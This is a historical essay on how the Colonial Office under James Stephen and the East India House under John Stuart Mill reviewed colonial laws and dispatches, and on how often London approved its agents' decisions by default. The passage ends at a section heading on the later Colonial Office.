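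In 1836 Stephen became permanent under-secretary and kept reviewing colonial laws. British History Online records that the office merged his reviewing post with the new one, so he did both jobs for about ten years. Rogers then took over the reviewing and continued it as an Emigration Commissioner. In 1849 a committee of inquiry wanted the work brought back into the Colonial Office, but Earl Grey, the Secretary of State, refused.

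### What London stopped

In the 1830s and 1840s the Colonial Office looked hardest at laws about courts and officials. It repeatedly rejected ordinances abolishing grand juries and closely examined any law that let lay magistrates or junior officials make rules or charge fees. Stanley objected to the Supreme Court Ordinance because it let judges make appointments and set fees, which he wanted under the governor's control and therefore ultimately under London's. According to Ward, the office took this approach because British governments were wary of decisions they could not review through the governor. The office even insisted that governors, not New Zealand's first town corporations, keep authority over lighthouses.

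London also stopped measures merely because it thought them unwise. Keith's chapter on *Imperial Control over the Internal Affairs of the Dominions* gives examples, mostly from before the colonies had ministers answerable to their own assemblies. In 1843 the governor of Canada reserved a bill against secret societies, his ministers resigned in protest, and London refused assent. In 1846 London disallowed a Canadian measure letting creditors seize an official's salary, on the ground that Britain had no such law. London also rejected two Newfoundland acts, one on the colony's street debts in 1858 and one on payments to a water company in 1859, in Keith's view because it thought the policy unsound.

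In 1864 the House of Commons asked for a list of the North American bills that governors had reserved since 1836 and those that London had then refused. The Colonial Office's reply, *Colonial bills, North America*, is 47 pages long and includes the wording of the refusals.

### Why so few disallowances?

Contemporaries agreed that disallowance was rare. In a minute of about 1850, now in the Public Record Office, Grey wrote that even in the West Indies the proportion of acts disallowed had been "very small indeed", although he thought London should supervise those colonies more closely because most of their people had no real representation. He also challenged critics to name one purely local act that the Crown had disallowed in the previous three and a half years. One possible example in Keith's list is an 1847 act incorporating Bytown (now Ottawa), which London disallowed in 1849. The town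 had grown up around a military canal, so the objection may have concerned imperial property, but Grey's implied claim that there were no such cases still seems slightly overstated.

Some acts escaped review. Ward finds that the office examined laws from some colonies haphazardly in the 1830s and 1840s. Colonies did not always send their laws promptly, and the office's filing and other work could delay their review for some time. In 1843, at Stanley's own suggestion, Western Australia passed a disallowed ordinance again, expecting Parliament to make it lawful soon, and nobody sent the new version to London for review.

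But London also read acts, disliked them and let them stand. Grey wrote that he had allowed laws he considered "highly injudicious" to operate, and gave Canadian bank charters as an example. The Treasury objected to them at length, and the governor put the objections to his council, which was not persuaded. The Crown then confirmed the acts, though Grey had not changed his mind. In other cases, he said, delaying confirmation had led a colony to amend its law. In 1845 the office objected to a Hong Kong ordinance that allowed the branding of gang members, but it ordered an immediate amendment instead of disallowing the ordinance, because a disallowance would have embarrassed the local government. A count of disallowances would leave out all of these cases, though each took up someone's time in London.

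Colonists could also anticipate objections. Stephen told Therry that the repugnancy rule was worth keeping because it might now and then prevent "some egregious absurdity". A law prevented this way would not appear in London's figures. Mills's tables offer some support for this effect. From 1846 to 1851 the governors of New South Wales assented to all 108 government bills that passed, but reserved 5 and refused 1 of the 84 from elected members. The officials who prepared government bills knew the governor's instructions and had probably dropped or redrafted anything that would break them. Elected members may also have proposed bolder laws.

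A less distant office also disallowed few acts. After 1867 the Canadian government in Ottawa, which was much closer to the provinces than London had been, could disallow provincial acts. *The Constitution of Canada* counts 33 disallowances among some 6,000 acts up to 1882, or about one in 180. The disallowance rate is therefore poor evidence of neglect. A better measure would be the number of acts on which no lawyer reported.

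## The Colonial Office under James Stephen, 1836 to 1847

The Colonial Office had to judge the laws that colonial legislatures passed and answer the governors' dispatches. Before 1836, no single official was responsible for reading all the dispatches. When James Stephen became permanent under-secretary in February of that year, he had every paper sent to him so that he could write on it the answer he recommended. Over the next eleven years, six successive Secretaries of State agreed with most of what he wrote. His critics concluded that he ruled the colonies himself, and historians still disagree about how far they were right.

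### The minute and the draft

Until then the two under-secretaries had divided the colonies between them by region. R. W. Hay was the permanent under-secretary, and the parliamentary under-secretary was a junior minister who left office with his party. Some of the senior clerks who looked after groups of colonies had become powerful. Stephen complained in 1832 that they had "virtually become under-secretaries" and often dealt with the Secretary of State in person.

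Stephen replaced this with a fixed route, which the Dictionary of Canadian Biography describes. When a dispatch arrived, the senior clerk of the department concerned, or his assistant, sent it with its enclosures to Stephen. In the vast majority of cases Stephen wrote a minute on it, which was a note recommending a decision. The paper then went to the parliamentary under-secretary and then the Secretary of State. Both usually did little more than note whether they agreed. It came back to Stephen, who drafted the reply or told a clerk what form it should take. The draft then went to both under-secretaries and the Secretary of State, any of whom could revise it.

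If a governor asked London to confirm his appointment of a harbour master, the minister would see the matter twice, each time after someone had already proposed an answer. He could agree just by writing his initials, but to disagree he had to find a reason of his own, perhaps in older files he had never opened.

Stephen's minute was normally the basis for rulings on appointments, legal points, and governors' administrative and financial decisions. On broader questions he set out the alternatives and, as the Dictionary of Canadian Biography puts it, "subtly pushed" the minister towards the one he preferred. The parliamentary under-secretary rarely challenged Stephen, and the Secretary of State even more rarely sided against him. So although three men read most papers, probably only Stephen examined the ordinary ones closely.

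Stephen made sure that the minister had all the relevant documents on every matter, important or trivial, so he did not get his way by withholding papers. He took responsibility for the details of carrying out a decision but never for its substance, which he regarded as the minister's. A Secretary of State with enough time could check a minute against the papers.

### Forty colonies and twenty-five officials

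Middleton, in *Corruption, despotism, and the Colonial Office, c. 1820–1850*, puts the Colonial Office's permanent staff at about twenty-five, for some forty dependencies. Most were clerks who mainly copied letters. The number hardly changed between 1833 and 1850, according to *Administrators of the British Empire* (2014), a British government history article. One department handled general business, and four others divided the colonies by region.

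Senior officials in the Colonial Office could not attend to one colony for long. *Ruling the World* (Lester, Boehme and Mitchell) describes Stephen's work in the first four months of 1838, when rebellion in Upper and Lower Canada was his main worry. He also dealt with a dispute at the Cape over treaties with the Xhosa, resisted a huge land grab in New South Wales, approved plans to survey the coast of South Australia, and reluctantly agreed to a mounted police force to punish Aboriginal people who were resisting settlers. A chief near Sierra Leone had seized eleven British subjects, and there were requests for more troops from Gibraltar and Heligoland. Slavery in the Caribbean, the Cape and Mauritius was due to end finally that year, and Stephen still had to advise exactly whom this would free. A short article on the same research, also titled *Ruling the world* (Boehme and Lester, 2021),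 quotes him telling his sister that he spent every day "keeping back the flood of papers from deluging us".

The best-known estimate of the office's correspondence came from a hostile critic, Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who promoted schemes for settling the colonies and resented the office's slowness to adopt them. In *A View of the Art of Colonization* (1849), he reported that the French colonial office had received 28,000 dispatches from Algeria alone in 1846, or 538 a week. He guessed that each of Britain's forty dependencies sent as many in a year as Algeria sent in a week, and concluded that London also received 28,000 a year. Forty times 538 is in fact about 21,500. If his guess was roughly right, nearly 70 dispatches arrived every working day, and a minister who spent four hours a day on them would have had three and a half minutes for each. At a third of that volume, he would have had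 about ten minutes for each, and would still have had to read the drafts.

Wakefield also wanted the House of Commons to obtain a list of all the dispatches of the previous ten years, showing when the office had received, acknowledged and substantially answered each one. The list would also identify those that had never had a substantial answer, and describe their subjects in enough detail for the House to judge whether they had needed one. This would have been better than his own estimate, and close to a count of approvals by default.

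Stephen chose not to pass more of the first reading to the clerks. According to BC Genesis, a Canadian archive of colonial dispatches, he considered most of the clerks less than mediocre and kept them to tedious work such as copying. He also discouraged them from seeing the Secretary of State privately.

Stephen had some reason for his low opinion of the clerks. They got their posts through family connections, rose by seniority and worked short hours. They regarded themselves as his social equals and resisted his attempts to regulate their attendance, work and holidays. In 1836 the office promoted Thomas Murdoch, one of the ablest clerks, from the fourth class to the second. The clerks he had overtaken complained vigorously, and in 1839 the office moved him down to the third class, though he kept the higher salary.

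Even so, the office had once made better use of its clerks. T. F. Elliot, who took over the North American department in 1833, had virtually done an under-secretary's job, and Murdoch had also had a good deal of responsibility there. Their successors were useful clerks and little more, although one of them, Edmund Harrison, was so conscientious that he apparently died of overwork in 1840. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, the clerks were also reluctant to tell Stephen when he had made a mistake. This was a serious weakness, because the minister usually accepted Stephen's minute and the clerks were most likely to notice an error of detail.

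### Mr. Mothercountry

In 1840 the politician Charles Buller published *Responsible Government for Colonies*, first written as newspaper articles. He argued that a colony with an elected assembly should have an executive that the assembly supported. Defenders of the existing system said that colonial governments were already responsible to the mother country. Buller asked who in Britain actually exercised this control.

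Buller argued that the permanent officials held the real power over the colonies, because Parliament and the public paid little attention to colonial affairs and the Secretary of State, who had the formal authority, never held office for long. The Spectator, reviewing Buller's book in May 1840, gave the number of recent Secretaries as ten, which fits the period since 1827 and averages about sixteen months each. Stephen served under thirteen between 1813 and 1847, according to a 2011 review of Paul Knaplund's *James Stephen and the British Colonial System 1813-1847*. Buller portrayed the officials as one character, an unknown man "in some back room" whom he called Mr. Mothercountry. Readers took him to be Stephen, who loathed the name.

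In the long extracts that The Spectator printed, Mr. Mothercountry gains his power through hard work, not plotting. He works day and night, at the office and at home, and calmly handles the papers at which "his superiors quail". Only he knows the principles on which earlier ministers acted. When a new case comes up, he can point to the one course consistent with previous measures, which he himself had dictated. The minister takes that course, which then commits the next minister.

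A new Secretary of State has heard about all this and resolves to act for himself. He soon meets a question he cannot answer, asks Mr. Mothercountry, likes the advice and asks again. If things go well, he trusts his adviser more, and if they go badly, he needs him even more because nobody else can get him out of the difficulty. Great men, Buller wrote, are "sure at last to fall under the dominion of any man" who saves them trouble.

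Buller said that Mr. Mothercountry generally managed the colonies better than the ministers placed over him. But he objected that nobody could hold this official responsible, and that the official learned about the colonies from the wrong material. The official mostly read complaints, answers to complaints and disputes between officials, so he came to believe that colonists cared about little else. By Buller's account, while conflict between French- and English-speaking inhabitants was breaking up society in Lower Canada, Mr. Mothercountry was writing well-reasoned dispatches about prerogative and precedent. More clerks would not have fixed this, because an official can read every paper that arrives and still miss something that nobody has reported.

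Buller was hardly neutral, since he and Wakefield belonged to a small group known as the Colonial Reformers. Helen Taft Manning, in *Who Ran the British Empire 1830-1850?*, traces the "legend" of an all-powerful Colonial Office to the two of them, and says they attacked Stephen because they were annoyed that the government had not accepted their group's proposals at once. The legend survived in a later history, *Europe and Africa*, which quotes Buller's back-room passage as evidence that Downing Street had controlled even unimportant details.

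Middleton finds that critics attacked the office for different and sometimes opposite reasons. Radicals thought the colonies had too few popular rights, while Tories accused the Whigs of granting constitutional liberties too early. The writer and politician George Cornewall Lewis could find "no intelligible or consistent view" behind the attacks. The attacks peaked around 1850 and had largely stopped within a few years. Some things had improved by then, including how the office recruited clerks, and several colonies had gained self-government. But Middleton attributes the decline mainly to prosperity and a calmer political mood. If complaints could fade for those reasons, their number is weak evidence of how well the office had been working.

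### What the initials meant

Buller's account of how an official gains power may still be right, whatever his motives for giving it. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography agrees that the minister usually only initialled papers, but sees this as a sign of success. In its view, the purpose of such an office is to reduce the number of questions that need an individual decision. Once the office had settled how to treat a certain kind of appointment or expense, it could treat the next one the same way, and the minister could save his time for unusual cases. On this view, the minister was still governing even when he only initialled papers.

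This is a good defence of the initials as long as the new case resembles the old one. But Stephen decided whether it did, so a minister who initialled his minute was relying on him for that judgment too.

As the crisis in the Canadas worsened, the cabinet took over decisions on the largest questions. Several of Stephen's memoranda formed the basis of its discussions between 1835 and 1837, but his was only one of many opinions it considered. From 1839 the office had a series of strong Secretaries of State who needed little instruction from him on the major Canadian questions. Public attacks on "King Stephen" continued in these years, although his influence on policy had already peaked.

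Officials in London also expected to do less than their critics supposed. In 1830 the Secretary of State, Sir George Murray, said that abstaining from "extraordinary activity" in the colonies was "a merit rather than a defect". Officials generally believed that the initiative in colonial government should come from the colonies.

Historians also disagree about the office's speed. R. B. Pugh, who wrote an influential study of the office, argued that Stephen "decelerated the machine" by insisting on regular written minutes, and brought some discredit on his department. This is plausible, because a clerk who might once have settled a small matter by talking to the minister now had to send the paper past three senior men, and then send the draft past them again.

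The Dictionary of Canadian Biography rejects Pugh's criticism. It finds that the office handled a rapidly increasing volume of business with only slight additions to its staff, who worked as fast as their political superiors would allow. By the 1840s, misplaced papers and other signs of confusion are harder to find in the records, which give the impression of an office working faster and faster.

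The two sides may be measuring different things. Minutes could have added several days to each reply while better habits elsewhere saved more than that. To settle the question, a historian would need to compare how long London took to answer dispatches after they arrived in the years just before and just after 1836. Philips's figures for the Board of Control make this comparison for Lord Ellenborough's changes, but the Dictionary of Canadian Biography gives nothing similar for Stephen's. The Dictionary's case is strongest on the volume of business. If business grew as fast as it says, a badly slowing office should have left large arrears, but the records seem to show fewer problems as time went on.

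### The province that London gave back

One famous decision offers a partial test of both views, although it came just before Stephen introduced his system. In December 1834 Xhosa forces attacked the eastern frontier of the Cape Colony. In May 1835, during the war, the governor, Sir Benjamin D'Urban, annexed several thousand square miles of Xhosa land and named it the Province of Queen Adelaide. He knew that neither party in Britain wanted to pay for a larger empire. When he reported the annexation to London, he did not yet know that Sir Robert Peel's government had fallen in April. His dispatch went to a new Secretary of State, Lord Glenelg.

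Glenelg rejected the annexation in a dispatch dated 26 December 1835. He made clear that, besides the governor's account, he had drawn heavily on letters that sharply criticised D'Urban's frontier policy. Those letters survive as copies without signatures or addresses. Two drafts of the dispatch also survive, one with comments and a revised one that King William IV approved. Treaties with the Xhosa replaced the annexation in December 1836. By then D'Urban's decision had shaped life on the frontier for more than a year, because London had been too far away to prevent it.

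Glenelg clearly used his own judgment in this case. His decision is consistent with that of a minister who left routine business to others and took up exceptional questions himself. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, no other Secretary of State of the period took more than a passing interest in the welfare of non-European peoples unless it had immediate political implications. The decision is also hard to reconcile with Buller's description of an office that hated any new course, since confirming what the governor had already done would have been much less trouble.

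Buller could have replied that Stephen was behind the decision. Stephen was then the office's legal counsel and assistant under-secretary. He and Glenelg were both evangelicals and had been friends since boyhood, and Stephen had a particularly strong influence over him. The decision may have been Glenelg's own, or Stephen's, or one that both would have reached separately. The result would look much the same in each case, and Stephen would have had little need to manipulate a minister who shared his convictions.

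The case is less informative about ordinary business. Glenelg could examine D'Urban's decision closely because other people had written to contradict the governor. Most appointments and road-building schemes had no such critics. The reversal also did not end the correspondence. The settlement that replaced the annexation led to a dispute over treaties with the Xhosa, which reached Stephen in early 1838.

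### One reader

Stephen rose early and worked late. When colleagues broke down under the constant dispatches and left London to recover, he stayed at his post "to give an example". By 1846 he had worked for the office for a third of a century and was exhausted. He wrote in his diary that year, "I think my zeal slackens & that my powers abate." Ged Martin discusses the diary in *James Stephen on Gladstone, 1846*.

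The diary covers the six months when W. E. Gladstone, the future Prime Minister, was Secretary of State, and it shows how much could depend on who held the other two posts. The new parliamentary under-secretary was Gladstone's brother-in-law Lord Lyttelton, aged twenty-eight. On his first day, 9 January, he was yawning after four hours at his desk and complained that he was breaking down. Stephen waited until half past six to send him a second box of papers, which Stephen thought "would probably break his back". Lyttelton soon left for the country, returned after three days, left again, and did not settle into the job until 4 February. The office carried on for most of that month without one of the three men who were supposed to read every paper, which suggests that it could manage without his reading.

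Gladstone was quite different. He worked as hard as Stephen and had already studied the affairs of South Australia on a parliamentary committee. By the end of January he was making his own policy on several questions. Stephen protested in writing against trusting Wakefield, but Gladstone went on to praise Wakefield's "signal ability" in a dispatch to the governor of New Zealand. Stephen was furious but could do nothing. Stephen's diary is a one-sided record of the relationship, and Martin warns that its harsh remarks about Gladstone come from a disillusioned and embittered man. Buller might have said that Gladstone would have become dependent in time, but Gladstone left office in July.

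The two men did agree about Sir John Eardley Wilmot, governor of the penal colony of Van Diemen's Land. The main official complaint against him was that he consistently sent London too little information. They also believed he had not taken sexual misconduct among the convicts seriously. Stephen pressed for a new governor, and Gladstone obtained the cabinet's approval.

Gladstone then added a charge of his own, telling Wilmot in a secret letter that rumours about Wilmot's private life meant he would never work in the colonial service again. Gladstone recalled many years later that the local bishop had assured him the matter was too notorious to need evidence. Stephen had warned him that such hearsay would not stand up in court. Wilmot fought back, the bishop denied any involvement, and Gladstone had to retreat, but Wilmot had died early in 1847. Buller's theory does not account for a failure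 like this, in which the permanent official gave sound advice on the evidence and the minister went ahead anyway.

In March 1846 Stephen asked to give up the under-secretaryship and keep only his legal work. Gladstone refused, partly because he did not want to fund this by cutting the salary of Stephen's successor. Gladstone was already arranging for an assistant under-secretary to help Stephen. British History Online gives the salary as £1,000, half of it charged to the Colonial Land and Emigration Board, where the assistant was also to be a commissioner. The post went to Frederic Rogers. Stephen needed the help, but when the Treasury approved the money he called it "the doom of my official importance", adding that he was very glad, which Martin doubts. The arrangement lapsed the following year.

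Stephen's eldest son died in October 1846. In 1847 Stephen fell seriously ill, took six months' leave and then resigned. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography judges that no one person could have replaced him, and the office divided his duties among three men. Rogers gave the legal advice, Elliot became assistant under-secretary, and Herman Merivale, a former professor of political economy at Oxford, took over as permanent under-secretary in May 1848. Stephen had recommended Merivale, though he knew him only by reputation.

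Merivale inherited Stephen's route for papers, and the office made no fundamental change to it until the 1870s. But he had little influence on policy at first. Earl Grey, who was Secretary of State until 1852, knew far more about the colonies than Merivale did, and still turned to Stephen when he needed help. Merivale's influence grew in the 1850s under less able and less knowledgeable ministers. This is much what Buller's theory predicts, since Merivale's post stayed the same and the main change was in how much his ministers knew.

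## East India House, 1830 to 1858: approval after the fact

While James Stephen read nearly everything that reached the Colonial Office, East India House divided similar work among several specialists. After James Mill died in 1836, Thomas Love Peacock became Examiner, and David Hill, a former Chief Secretary at Madras, ranked next to him. John Stuart Mill came third, on £1,200 a year. For the next two decades he was mainly responsible for the political dispatches, which dealt with the princely states and the frontiers. Even in this better-staffed office, most of what Mill drafted approved acts of the Indian governments, which suggests that London did not approve them only because it lacked people to examine them.

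### Mill's workload

Mill kept a list of his dispatches, which records about 1,700 over thirty-five years, some 1,500 of them political. In 1837 he drafted 34, which fill about 1,200 pages, and in 1844 he drafted 88, which fill about 2,120. The pages are in a copyist's generously spaced handwriting. If he worked six days a week and took his four weeks of leave, he averaged about four of these pages a day in 1837 and seven in 1844.

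On 30 June 1837 Mill told the historian Thomas Carlyle that he had "very little to do here at present". He had cleared his backlog, and new work was arriving more slowly than he could do it. He said that business always came to him in fits, and he was using the lull to get on with a book on logic. Martin Moir, in his introduction to Mill, says that Mill wrote both his *System of Logic* and his *Principles of Political Economy* on Company stationery, almost certainly in office hours.

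One cheerful letter is limited evidence of Mill's workload. He had taken more than three months' leave in 1836 and had come back to a pile of work that made him feel "a thorough mechanical drudge". In 1838 he drafted 77 dispatches. The page counts also leave out how much he had to read before writing.

Better evidence of spare capacity comes from the end of Mill's career. In 1857 his colleague William Thornton, who handled public works, suffered a nervous illness and could do no mental work for nearly a year. Mill did Thornton's job as well as his own for twelve months, which meant about 48 extra drafts. By then Mill was Examiner, running the whole office, and was still drafting more than fifty political dispatches a year. The drafting staff can hardly have been overwhelmed if one man could take on another's entire job during the great Indian revolt.

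Moir writes that "in many or most instances" the political dispatches gave the Directors' approval to measures already taken in India, with some advice or criticism. Occasionally Mill stated a broader principle, usually about how far the British should interfere inside a princely state. That question recurred in the twenty or so dispatches he wrote about Oudh between 1828 and 1856. Moir gives no count of approvals and refusals, so "many or most" is an impression, though it comes from a former archivist of the India Office records.

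### What London could still undo

In June 1852 Mill gave evidence to a House of Lords committee reviewing how Britain governed India. A member said that the home government had absolute control over the government in India, and asked how far it should use that control. Mill replied that London could set aside "very few acts" of the Indian government once they were done.

He said London could stop officials from making corrupt profits if it detected them, cancel improper appointments, and control salaries and the size of establishments. It could also redress the grievances of individuals, and he said it often did. But it had very little power to interfere usefully in most general political measures after the event.

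These exceptions could all be reversed fairly easily. London could stop a wrongly granted salary the next year, but it could not undo a war or a broken alliance. Moir finds the same pattern in Mill's dispatches. Mill was most critical of officials' financial claims and the cost of the political establishments, and on these matters he would tell the government in India to reverse a decision it had already made.

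For everything else, Mill thought London did most good by criticising freely and laying down principles for later cases. The Chairmen had defended late replies to Lord Ellenborough on much the same ground in 1829. Mill weakened that defence by admitting that governments dislike committing themselves to any principle wider than the case in front of them, and he thought the Directors were perhaps more reluctant than they used to be.

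He suggested that this was because they were taking more interest. Before 1834 an overloaded committee of senior Directors had read the papers rather cursorily. Afterwards all the Directors could serve on the committees that examined the drafts, and they raised more objections, which made it harder to write a general statement that a majority would accept. The reform improved the examination of each reply, but it may therefore have made the replies less useful as guidance, which was what Mill valued most in them.

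### Paper, delay or deference?

The frequent approvals have at least three possible explanations. Officials in London may have had too many documents to examine, their answers may have come too late to matter, or they may have deferred to the officials in India.

London still received a great deal of paper. Mill told the Lords that Indian officials were "obliged to write so quick, that they generally write at great length". The order to write abstracts had done little, if anything, to shorten their letters. London had also required quarterly letters on miscellaneous business, because it had found that many subjects "went unreported altogether". Acts that nobody reported stood by default, and employing more readers in London would not have changed that.

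But the volume of correspondence is a poor explanation for the approvals Mill drafted when he had time to spare. If haste had made him lenient, his replies should have become more critical in slack periods. Comparing the 34 dispatches of 1837 with the 88 of 1844 would test this directly, but Moir does not do so. Even when Mill had time, the Chairmen and the Board may still have been short of it.

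Delay explains more, because its effect varied with the subject. On frontier wars and diplomacy, London could rarely give its opinion before the governments in India acted. On land revenue, the courts, education and public works, those governments could discuss a new policy with London before adopting it. Mill gave more guidance on future policy when the decision was still open. According to Moir, his non-political dispatches, like his political ones, mostly reviewed what had already happened, but from time to time they stated a policy for India to follow. The clearest examples are among the seventeen or so he wrote on education between 1825 and 1836.

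An earlier case shows how London could respond when India asked before acting. In February 1829 the Bengal government wrote that it was thinking of moving temporarily from Calcutta to the north-western provinces. The letter reached London on 17 June. Peter Auber, the Company's Secretary, told a House of Commons committee in 1832 that a refusal was ready in sixteen days, of which the Board had taken five. The letter had taken four months to arrive, but London could still refuse because the government had not yet moved.

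By 1852 an answer to an urgent question could reach India within six months of the question being sent, and sometimes sooner, which was far quicker than before 1830. Faster replies helped with proposals, but a rebuke could not undo a war, whether it arrived after six months or two years.

Deference is the hardest of the three to isolate. One of Mill's questioners raised the deposition of the Raja of Satara, a prince in western India, as an example of how many checks a decision passed through. The British Resident at Satara reported to Bombay, where the Governor and each member of his council recorded an opinion. Their decision needed the consent of the Governor-General's government, and the Directors and the Board could then have reversed it. Mill regarded such written review as the best security India had. But everyone after the Resident worked largely from papers earlier reviewers had written,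 and each new agreement must have made it more awkward for the next reviewer to object. By the time the case reached London, reversing the decision would have meant overruling two governments and restoring the prince.

Some of London's apparent deference may have come from officials in India anticipating its views. Mill said the Indian government almost always knew fairly well, from earlier dispatches, whether London would approve. If he was right, officials in India were dropping proposals they expected London to reject, as officials in New South Wales probably did with bills, and the approvals partly show that they were following London's earlier dispatches.

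One of his questioners tested this with the abolition of a long list of duties on the north-western frontier in 1843. Mill, who did not handle revenue, answered that he did not know whether London had approved of it at the time, "but it was sanctioned". So London could sanction a measure it had never wanted. Karl Marx, in *The Government of India*, a newspaper article of July 1853, attributes a stronger version of this to the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay. In Marx's hostile summary, Macaulay told Parliament that individual governors had made all the improvements in India on their own responsibility and against the Directors' wishes. Macaulay's examples included the suppression of suttee, the burning of widows, and the freeing of the press. If so, London approved such measures only because they were already done and it did not care to undo them, not because it trusted the governors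 or was overworked.

On this evidence, delay explains the political approvals better than the volume of correspondence does, at least at the drafting desk. But faster mail would not have removed the problem, because a Governor-General could still act first and write afterwards.

### How often the Board changed a draft

The Board of Control reviewed the Directors' replies. Auber told the 1832 committee that East India House had sent the Board 7,978 official drafts in the seventeen years from 1814 to 1831. The Board altered 690 of them. The Directors protested about 109 of the altered drafts, and the Board agreed to modify its changes to some extent in 76 of those cases.

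(Auber's dates also settle which of Philips's two conflicting totals is right: the number of replies did rise from about 190 a year to about 470.)

The Board therefore passed 91 per cent of the official drafts without changing a word. But several spot checks by Moir suggest that it altered most of Mill's political drafts, if only slightly, at the earlier, unofficial stage of previous communication. Mill told the Lords that the Board changed a draft "in principle and substance" less than once in a hundred times.

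| What the estimate covers | Source | Share the Board altered |
|---|---|---|
| Mill's political drafts, in previous communication | Moir's spot checks | More than half, many perhaps slightly |
| Official drafts in all departments, 1814–31 | Auber's count | 8.6 per cent |
| Changes of principle and substance, as of 1852 | Mill's estimate | Under 1 per cent |

These figures come from different periods and departments, but they can all be true. Suppose the Board altered 60 of every 100 drafts in previous communication, and East India House accepted the changes. The Board would have little left to correct when the same 100 drafts came back officially, and might alter only 9. A historian who had only the official drafts would calculate an approval rate of 91 per cent, although at most 40 had passed both stages untouched. The official figure would be the same if the Board had read nothing at either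 stage and a clerk had tidied up 9 drafts.

Some of the Board's influence does not show in the drafts. Mill conceded that the Chairmen, who talked to the President constantly and knew his views, seldom sent up a dispatch they knew he would oppose, unless they wanted their disagreement on record. A President who had made his opinions clear could therefore approve nearly every dispatch and still get the policies he wanted.

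A simple count of "altered" drafts would also treat a change of wording as equal to a reversal of policy. In 1807 the Directors recalled Lord William Bentinck, the Governor of Madras, and their draft cited the recent mutiny at Vellore and other parts of his administration. The Board replaced these reasons with a vague reference to recent "circumstances" but left the recall in place. In 1805, by contrast, it had cancelled outright a draft, signed by 23 Directors, that censured the policy of Lord Wellesley's government in Bengal.

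More importantly, all these rates measure how often the Board agreed with the Directors, not how often London agreed with its governments in India. The Board might leave unchanged a dispatch that severely rebuked a governor, or spend a week rewording one that approved everything he had done. A historian would have to read the dispatches to learn how often London disapproved of its governments' acts.

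The count also leaves out the orders on war and diplomacy that the Board sent through the Secret Committee. These orders did not go through the elaborate review at East India House. Auber put the number of secret dispatches since 1784 at about 450 or 460, fewer than ten a year. But Marx points out that such dispatches included the orders for the Afghan and Burmese wars and the occupation of Sind, about which the full Court of Directors knew no more than the public did. John Kaye, who joined the Examiner's office in 1856, concluded that the President "was in reality the Secret Committee".

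### Government by clerks

In 1853 Parliament had to decide whether to continue the Company's powers, and critics attacked the whole system of review. Marx argued that the clerks had turned the government of India into "one immense writing-machine". He said the President and the Directors did not really govern India because both depended on their permanent clerks, and the President's clerks knew India only through papers from East India House.

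His most striking figure came from Lord Broughton, a former President of the Board, who had told a committee on official salaries that a single dispatch once arrived with 45,000 pages of collection. That is more than all the collections East India House sent to the Board in 1812–13. At two minutes a page, one reader would have needed 1,500 hours, or 250 of the Company's six-hour working days. Broughton had presumably chosen an extreme case. Nobody could have examined such a collection in full, so the President would have depended on whoever chose the pages he saw.

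Marx also quoted John Dickinson of the India Reform Society, which wanted to abolish the Court of Directors. Dickinson said that the Chairmen relied mainly on the clerks during previous communication, the stage when the two offices settled most questions. Even in public meetings of the Company's shareholders, he wrote, a secretary sat beside the Chairman, whispering to him and prompting him "as if he were a mere puppet". Dickinson thought the minister in the other office was no less dependent on his staff.

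The Company's own evidence gives some support for this. Mill told the Lords that on "a vast mass of ordinary business" the Chairman gave no instructions beforehand and the staff saw no need to ask for any. The official in charge of the correspondence was expected to have formed an opinion, and in ordinary matters he usually suggested the answer.

But some Chairmen did challenge the drafts. In a letter to his wife in March 1854, Mill described his trouble getting drafts past Sir James Weir Hogg. He had to explain and defend them, and to alter them "so as to spoil it as little as I could". Hogg's successors, Russell Ellice and John Oliphant, were easier to satisfy. Mill was the drafter throughout, so how closely anyone checked his work depended a good deal on who was in the chair.

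Marx was also careless in claiming that the Directors' committees rotated every year, so that a financier might deal with justice one year and the army the next. Philips says the Company chose members of the new committees for their qualifications. Mill acknowledged that some Directors had to stand down each year, but said this rarely interrupted business because the committees tried to finish their work before the change.

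The radical politician John Bright made a more careful case in the Commons on 3 June 1853. He was answering Sir Charles Wood, the President of the Board, who had just spoken for five hours in favour of keeping the double government in an amended form. Bright complained that this arrangement produced "a Government of secrecy and irresponsibility". He did not accuse the Directors of wanting to govern badly, and he thought any other twenty-four men in their position would do about as well.

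Bright said that the Board had more to do than any such body could do properly. It had also averaged a new President every two years for thirty years, with three in the previous year alone. He quoted George Campbell, who had written a book on Indian government, as saying that when people in India heard that a measure had gone to the Directors, they often took this to mean "an indefinite postponement". This is almost the reverse of approval by default. A government in India that asked permission might wait indefinitely, while a decision it had already acted on was likely to stand, so an impatient governor would have had reason to act first.

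Wood asked the House not to judge India's progress by English standards. He also rejected a petition from the Madras Native Association as a "tissue of exaggeration and misrepresentation". He said, for example, that it treated a British Act of 1787 as recent Indian legislation and quoted an 1837 report as the latest information on irrigation. To check the petition further, he had written to the Governor of Madras, who replied that he had first heard of it from local newspapers complaining that they could not get a copy. These errors may well have been real, but Wood was asking the government under criticism to help him judge its critics, much as the Colonial Office did when it sent a colonist's complaint back to the colony's governor.

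### The Company's answer

Mill had already given the best defence of the system in 1852. He argued that because the Board could overrule the Directors on any dispatch, the Directors' only power was the strength of their reasons. They therefore had a strong motive to study each case thoroughly and employ the ablest drafters they could find. Two separate staffs then examined the result. Mill said that a single Secretary of State running India would be free to ignore his subordinates, and that Parliament knew too little about India to restrain him. This would be "the most complete despotism that could possibly exist" in a country like Britain.

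This is a good answer to the charge that nobody examined the papers properly, but it is less convincing on Bright's charge that nobody was responsible for the outcome, as Mill's later writing shows. In 1852 he told the Lords that the Directors had "virtually the largest share in the administration", because the Board adopted the great majority of their drafts. Early in 1858, after the revolt, he drafted the Company's petition to Parliament against its abolition. In it, the Company argued that the minister had the deciding voice and could order a draft on any subject, so the Crown's ministers were accountable for everything that had been done or left undone, and the Directors only for what they had promoted.

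Both descriptions are defensible, because one is about who wrote the replies and the other is about who could refuse them. But a body that calls itself the main author when things go well and the junior partner after a disaster is doing what Bright had complained of. The petition did, however, claim for the Directors their full share of responsibility for how Britain had governed India, and called it a matter of pride.

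Parliament ended the Company's rule in August 1858. A Secretary of State for India took over the powers of both the Company and the Board, with a council of fifteen to advise him. The Directors chose seven of the council's first members. The Secretary of State had to show the council his dispatches before sending them, unless they were secret or urgent. He could overrule the council on most subjects.

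## The Colonial Office, 1870 to 1907: fewer papers for the minister

James Stephen read nearly every paper that came into the Colonial Office and sent most of them on to the Secretary of State. By 1902 more than 53,000 papers were arriving each year, and the minister saw only a fraction. Officials at three or four levels below him settled the rest in his name.

### Letters and telegrams, 1866 to 1886

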